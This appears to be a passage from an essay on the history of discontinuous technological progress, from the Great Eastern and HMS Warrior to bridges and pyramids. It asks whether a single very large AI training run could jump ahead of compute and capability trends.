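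Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* measures the jump by the time until another ship caught up, which was 41 years for length. AI Impacts instead measures it against the previous trend. The time until another ship catches up is known only afterwards, and the record-breaker itself can affect it. The Great Eastern was notorious for losing money, which may have discouraged imitators. If it had been profitable, others might have copied it within a few years.

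The ship also looks less extreme when measured by length. It was nearly twice as long as its predecessors, and a ship nearly twice as large in every dimension has about six times the volume. Sempere relied mainly on a list of European passenger ships from the nineteenth century onward, because records of ancient ships are poor. A separate list of large sailing vessels gave similar results. The Persia, at 119 metres, seems to have been slightly longer than the Thalamegos, a 115-metre ship of about 200 BC, although Sempere says that no ship in Europe before the Great Eastern was.

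### Iron hulls and HMS Warrior

Shipbuilders could hardly have made the Great Eastern out of wood. The British frigates Mersey and Orlando, the longest wooden warships in the navy at about 335 feet, were less than half as long, and the strain still opened their seams. Iron removed this limit, and it also seems to explain the largest jump among the warships. HMS Warrior, launched in December 1860, was one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls. Its tonnage, 6,039 tons, was 77 years ahead of the exponential trend, and its displacement was 59 years ahead.

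Iron only partly explains the Great Eastern's size, because the Great Britain and the Persia also had iron hulls and were about a sixth as large. Iron had made much larger ships possible for some years before anyone built one. Brunel added a reason to build one and a stronger design, with a double hull and internal walls that divided the ship into watertight compartments.

Grace observes, apparently half joking, that discontinuities are more likely when Brunel is involved, and gives Warrior as an earlier ship that he designed. The claim about Warrior seems to be a mistake. The navy ordered the ship in May 1859, more than a year after the launch of the Great Eastern, and Brunel died that September. Isaac Watts and Thomas Lloyd designed Warrior, adapting the Mersey's hull to iron to reduce the risk. The AI Impacts page on ships instead links Warrior to John Scott Russell, the naval architect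 who built the Great Eastern with Brunel. Russell had argued within the navy for iron warships, and some people call Warrior a "Russell ship".

### The wrong ocean

The Great Eastern never sailed the route it was sized for. Building and launching it ruined the Eastern Steam Navigation Company. The next owners cut its coal capacity and put it on the Atlantic, where much smaller ships could already carry all the fuel they needed. On its first crossing, in June 1860, it had 35 paying passengers and a crew of 418. Its owners had expected to take in $700,000 from that American season but took in $120,000.

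Many historians have called the Great Eastern a failure that was too far ahead of the technology of its day, but *The Technological Origins of the Modern Ocean Liners* (Lebiedowski 2005) argues that it was an engineering success despite being a financial disaster. According to Lebiedowski, later liners adopted its flat cellular bottom and watertight compartments, and it lost money because it was badly managed and was used on the cold North Atlantic without heating. The 1862 accident supports the case for the engineering, because the inner hull held and the ship reached New York under its own power.

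The commercial side is harder to judge because nobody tried the ship on the Australian run. The historian Angus Buchanan, whom Grace quotes, thought there was never enough traffic to the Far East to fill it. If so, Brunel was right about water resistance but overestimated demand. A huge hull lowers the cost per passenger or ton of cargo, but that advantage disappears when most of the space is empty.

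The ship finally found suitable work laying telegraph cable. After an auction in 1864, its new owners hired it out, and workers replaced some of its saloons with cable tanks. In 1866 it laid the first lasting cable across the Atlantic, an event that is also among AI Impacts' ten large and robust ones. Grace considered whether the prospect of such work could have helped fund so large a ship, but had not heard of anyone intending it for cables.

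## Do these cases show what one large AI training run could do?

An AI model learns from data in a single computing job called a training run. Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Making a run larger mostly takes more money, so a very large run might be comparable to the Great Eastern. One rich backer could pay for a run far larger than any before, and the resulting model might be far more capable than the trend would predict.

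AI Impacts uses the frequency of jumps only as a first guess, or base rate, for how likely a jump in AI is, and does not compare these cases to a training run. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, its page on AI with the full range of human abilities, finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in anything else. The page calls the base rate extremely low, but AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps when it was written. After the full survey, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

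In an online discussion of the survey, one participant half-jokingly likened Brunel to Elon Musk and guessed that Musk's companies were more likely than others to build something really big. Musk's AI company, xAI, later trained Grok 4, the largest known training run according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

### Why a single backer might matter

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere suggests that the Great Eastern may be a proof of concept that a lone individual who is exploring, or who directly disregards economic incentives, can cause a fair-sized jump. One example shows only that such a jump is possible. Sempere also warns that the ship came up because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often such jumps happen.

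Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change came with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when a new ceramic put it 140 years ahead of the earlier trend, and by 5.7 kelvin a year from then on. If the link is real, a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely, and so matters more if it happens. Grace, who noticed the pattern, calls it a quick observation that needs checking.

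Part of the link between jumps and faster growth probably comes from the method. When a trend speeds up, the researchers compare the first fast step with the old slow rate, so that step can count as many years of progress even if it is no larger than the ones after it. Jumps also don't always bring faster growth. In six of the twenty trends with discontinuities, none of the discontinuities coincided with a sharp change of pace. The pyramid builders did speed up, but they kept up their new pace for only about a century.

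### Size jumps more easily than performance

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measure. A product feature is a property of a usable object that is good to have but is not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure comes close to the purpose itself, such as how much cotton a worker can gin in a day. Technical features are basic physical quantities, such as the brightness of a lamp. AI Impacts gives these rates:

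| Type of trend | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The 22 trends that are not product features averaged 0.7 discontinuities each, compared with 4.6 for product features. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because about fifty of the 73 discontinuities in product features come from seven trends: four for the heights of structures, two for warships and one for bridges. The height records overlap so much that the Empire State Building counts four times. Without those seven trends, the average for product features falls to about 2.6, still well above 0.7.

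Training compute is a kind of size, and people want it for the ability it produces. Ships and towers may therefore be some guide to how large a run somebody might pay for, but they are a poor guide to how capable the model would be. The six performance trends are a closer match for ability. They had only two discontinuities, neither large, but six trends is a small sample. AI Impacts also found no discontinuity in the two AI trends it studied, chess ratings and errors in image recognition. It did not include Go, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged in 2016 that the program AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend.

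AI Impacts has a theory of why size can jump when value does not. The theory responds to the "payoff thresholds" argument, which holds that steady technical progress can bring a sudden gain, as when boats improve until they can reach the next island. In reply, AI Impacts supposes that guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and that a gun would become a hundred times as useful at just over 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. If they did, bullet speed would jump, but buyers would be paying nearly a hundred times the price for a hundred times the usefulness.

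AI Impacts doesn't know how well the evidence supports this theory, but nuclear weapons seem to fit it. Their energy per unit of weight was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend, yet they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion of a given size. The Great Eastern fits too, since it was a huge ship that lost its owners money.

The argument gives some reason to doubt a leap in value for money, but much less reason to doubt a leap in power. Nuclear weapons shifted power between countries whether or not they were good value, because a government was prepared to pay for them. A hugely expensive AI model that was far ahead of its rivals could do the same.

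The "brain scaling" argument more directly supports the idea that one large training run could produce a jump. Humans have larger brains than other apes and have been vastly more successful, so more computing hardware might also bring disproportionate gains. AI Impacts replies that if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level. One run could pull far ahead only if the opportunity appeared suddenly.

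This reply depends on developers being able to see the opportunity. Most engineers of the 1830s had missed the advantage of larger steamships, which gave Brunel the chance to act on it. A decade ago, a backer who was alone in expecting large training runs to pay off might have had a similar chance. Today several companies are betting very large sums on them, so it is much harder for one developer to be alone in seeing the opportunity.

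### What do bridges have to do with algorithms?

In a written discussion in 2021, Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more basic doubt. Suppose some undiscovered algorithm can do science as well as a person without enormous amounts of computing power. Bensinger saw no reason why sudden changes in ship sizes or bridge lengths would be more common in a world where that algorithm exists than in one where it doesn't. Yudkowsky strongly agreed.

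Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the other side of the discussion, answered that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that larger rewards usually attract more people to do it. Most technologies therefore improve fairly gradually on the measures people care about, and Christiano expected AI to do so too. On this view, bridges are relevant because people were trying hard to improve them, even though they have nothing else in common with AI.

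In Christiano's view, a single backer can produce a giant improvement only if the effort it funds is large compared with everything that came before in its field. This gets harder as the field grows. Spending a hundred times more than anyone else is easy when it means $1 million and difficult when it means $100 million, and at $10 billion Christiano expected it only for the most important tasks.

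Bensinger seems right that we cannot learn from ships and bridges whether a powerful new algorithm remains to be discovered. They are more relevant to a training run that differs from earlier ones mainly in its cost, because they give some idea of how often one project outspends or outbuilds all others.

The participants also looked for events that would distinguish their views. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before AI had much effect on world economic growth. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of a proof before sustained growth of 7% a year. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI and without any such growth. This favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because Christiano had thought it fairly likely too.

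The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological anchors*, takes the Great Eastern as the starting point for a parable. A Victorian scientist wants to predict when ships will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist decides that a ship will too once it is as big as the Moon. Ships passed 100 metres in about 1843 and 200 metres in 1858, a doubling in 15 years, which the scientist rounds up to 18 because the Great Eastern is an outlier. Using a deliberately loose figure of 350,000 metres for the Moon, ships need another 10.8 doublings, and spaceships arrive in 2052. (Alexander cheerfully admits to fudging the numbers to get that year, which matched the median of a real AI forecast based on computing power.)

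The scientist mistakenly extrapolates an easily measured quantity, when space travel depended on inventing rockets. The parable is a poor match for training compute in one way, since longer ships were no closer to reaching space, while larger runs have generally produced better models. But the comparison with the Great Eastern has a similar weakness, because a jump in the size of a run would produce a jump in ability only if size had been limiting ability.

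### How large would the run have to be?

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of the most advanced language models has been growing about fivefold a year. On an exponential trend, the AI Impacts method becomes:

*discontinuity = ln(new run ÷ old record) ÷ ln(5) − years since the old record*

At fivefold growth a year, a run that immediately followed the record and was six times as large would be about 1.1 years ahead of the trend. To count as a discontinuity, it would have to be at least ten years ahead, which means 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, times as large as the record. The growth rate is uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold. At 4.5-fold a year, the sixfold run would be 1.2 years ahead, and a run ten years ahead would have to be about 3.4 million times as large as the record.

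The next table shows the same calculation for the three feats of construction. Its last column shows how long training compute normally takes to grow by the same multiple.

| Structure | Size relative to the old record | Published discontinuity (years) | Equivalent growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington Bridge | 1.9 times | 132 | 5 months |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 4.8 times | ~9,000 | 12 months |
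| Great Eastern | 6.1 times | 416 | 13 months |

Nobody could buy a run ten million times larger than the record. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace would take more than 17 years to grow ten-million-fold. Training for longer would not help much either. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the leading models to reach that limit around 2027. A smaller leap is more plausible. Epoch AI also finds that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top developers, so somebody with enough money could try to bring more of it together.

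If training compute grew more slowly, a leap of any given size would equal more years of growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of past growth to longer training runs, and runs cannot keep getting longer. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales do now, a leap as large as the Great Eastern's would equal two years of growth, and a ten-year jump would need a run about 9,500 times larger than the previous largest.

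These calculations also support one reader's objection to the survey that counting in years hides jumps in fields that move fast. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a good example. Christiano read the 2017 paper that introduced it as showing that it matched earlier English-to-German translation systems with about a hundredth of the training compute, and he accepted this as evidence against gradual progress. But at fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold saving equals less than three years of growth.

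The problem is worse for measures of ability. The evaluator METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for public models. A jump equal to ten years of progress at that rate would take it to more than thirty million years. No plausible model could pass that test, so the lack of ten-year jumps in recent AI is not much evidence that AI progress is smooth.

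The reader proposed measuring jumps against the general pace of technology instead of in calendar years. Counting multiples of the old record would be simpler, but it has the opposite fault of making ordinary progress in a fast-moving field look like a jump. Training compute ordinarily grows by as large a multiple every 13 months as the Great Eastern achieved over the previous record. For AI, a threshold of several months of progress would be more useful than one of ten years, because a lead of several months could matter a great deal when abilities double in less than four.

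### How the largest runs have turned out

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, after a run of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A year later it was still the largest run that Epoch AI knew of, although fivefold growth would have taken the record to 2.5 × 10²⁷ by then. Companies do not always disclose their training compute, so there may have been larger ones.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came from another very large training run, which Epoch AI says took place across several computing clusters. Both models disappointed people who had expected more from their size. This was probably because developers could then gain far more by spending extra compute on the later stages of training, where models learn to reason through problems. Making the models larger may well have helped, but it was an expensive way to improve them and did not put either company years ahead.

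Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI ability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, less than a fifth as many as Grok 4, and some of them advanced the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gain from algorithms at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run six times as large as its rivals but using methods a year older would only match them.

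Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A rich backer might therefore gain more by funding thousands of experiments than one enormous run, which makes the Great Eastern a poor model for how spending leads to progress in AI.

The best recent candidate for a jump in ability is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* implies a lead of just over six months, after subtracting the two months that had passed. Anthropic's own capabilities index shows a similar lead of about five months, with the model 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. The next Claude model, Opus 4.7, was back within the margin of error of the old trend, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview and so could not show whether progress at the frontier had changed pace.

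There is better evidence of a lasting change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of ability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A new way of training and using models seems to have changed the trend more than any single leap in size did.

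Even a lead of five or six months depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no measure on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. The Eiffel Tower's height is a definite number of metres, but its lead still ranged from 54 to 10,000 years depending on which earlier structures were counted. With AI, researchers must also choose what to measure, and a model far ahead of the trend on one test may be close to it on another.
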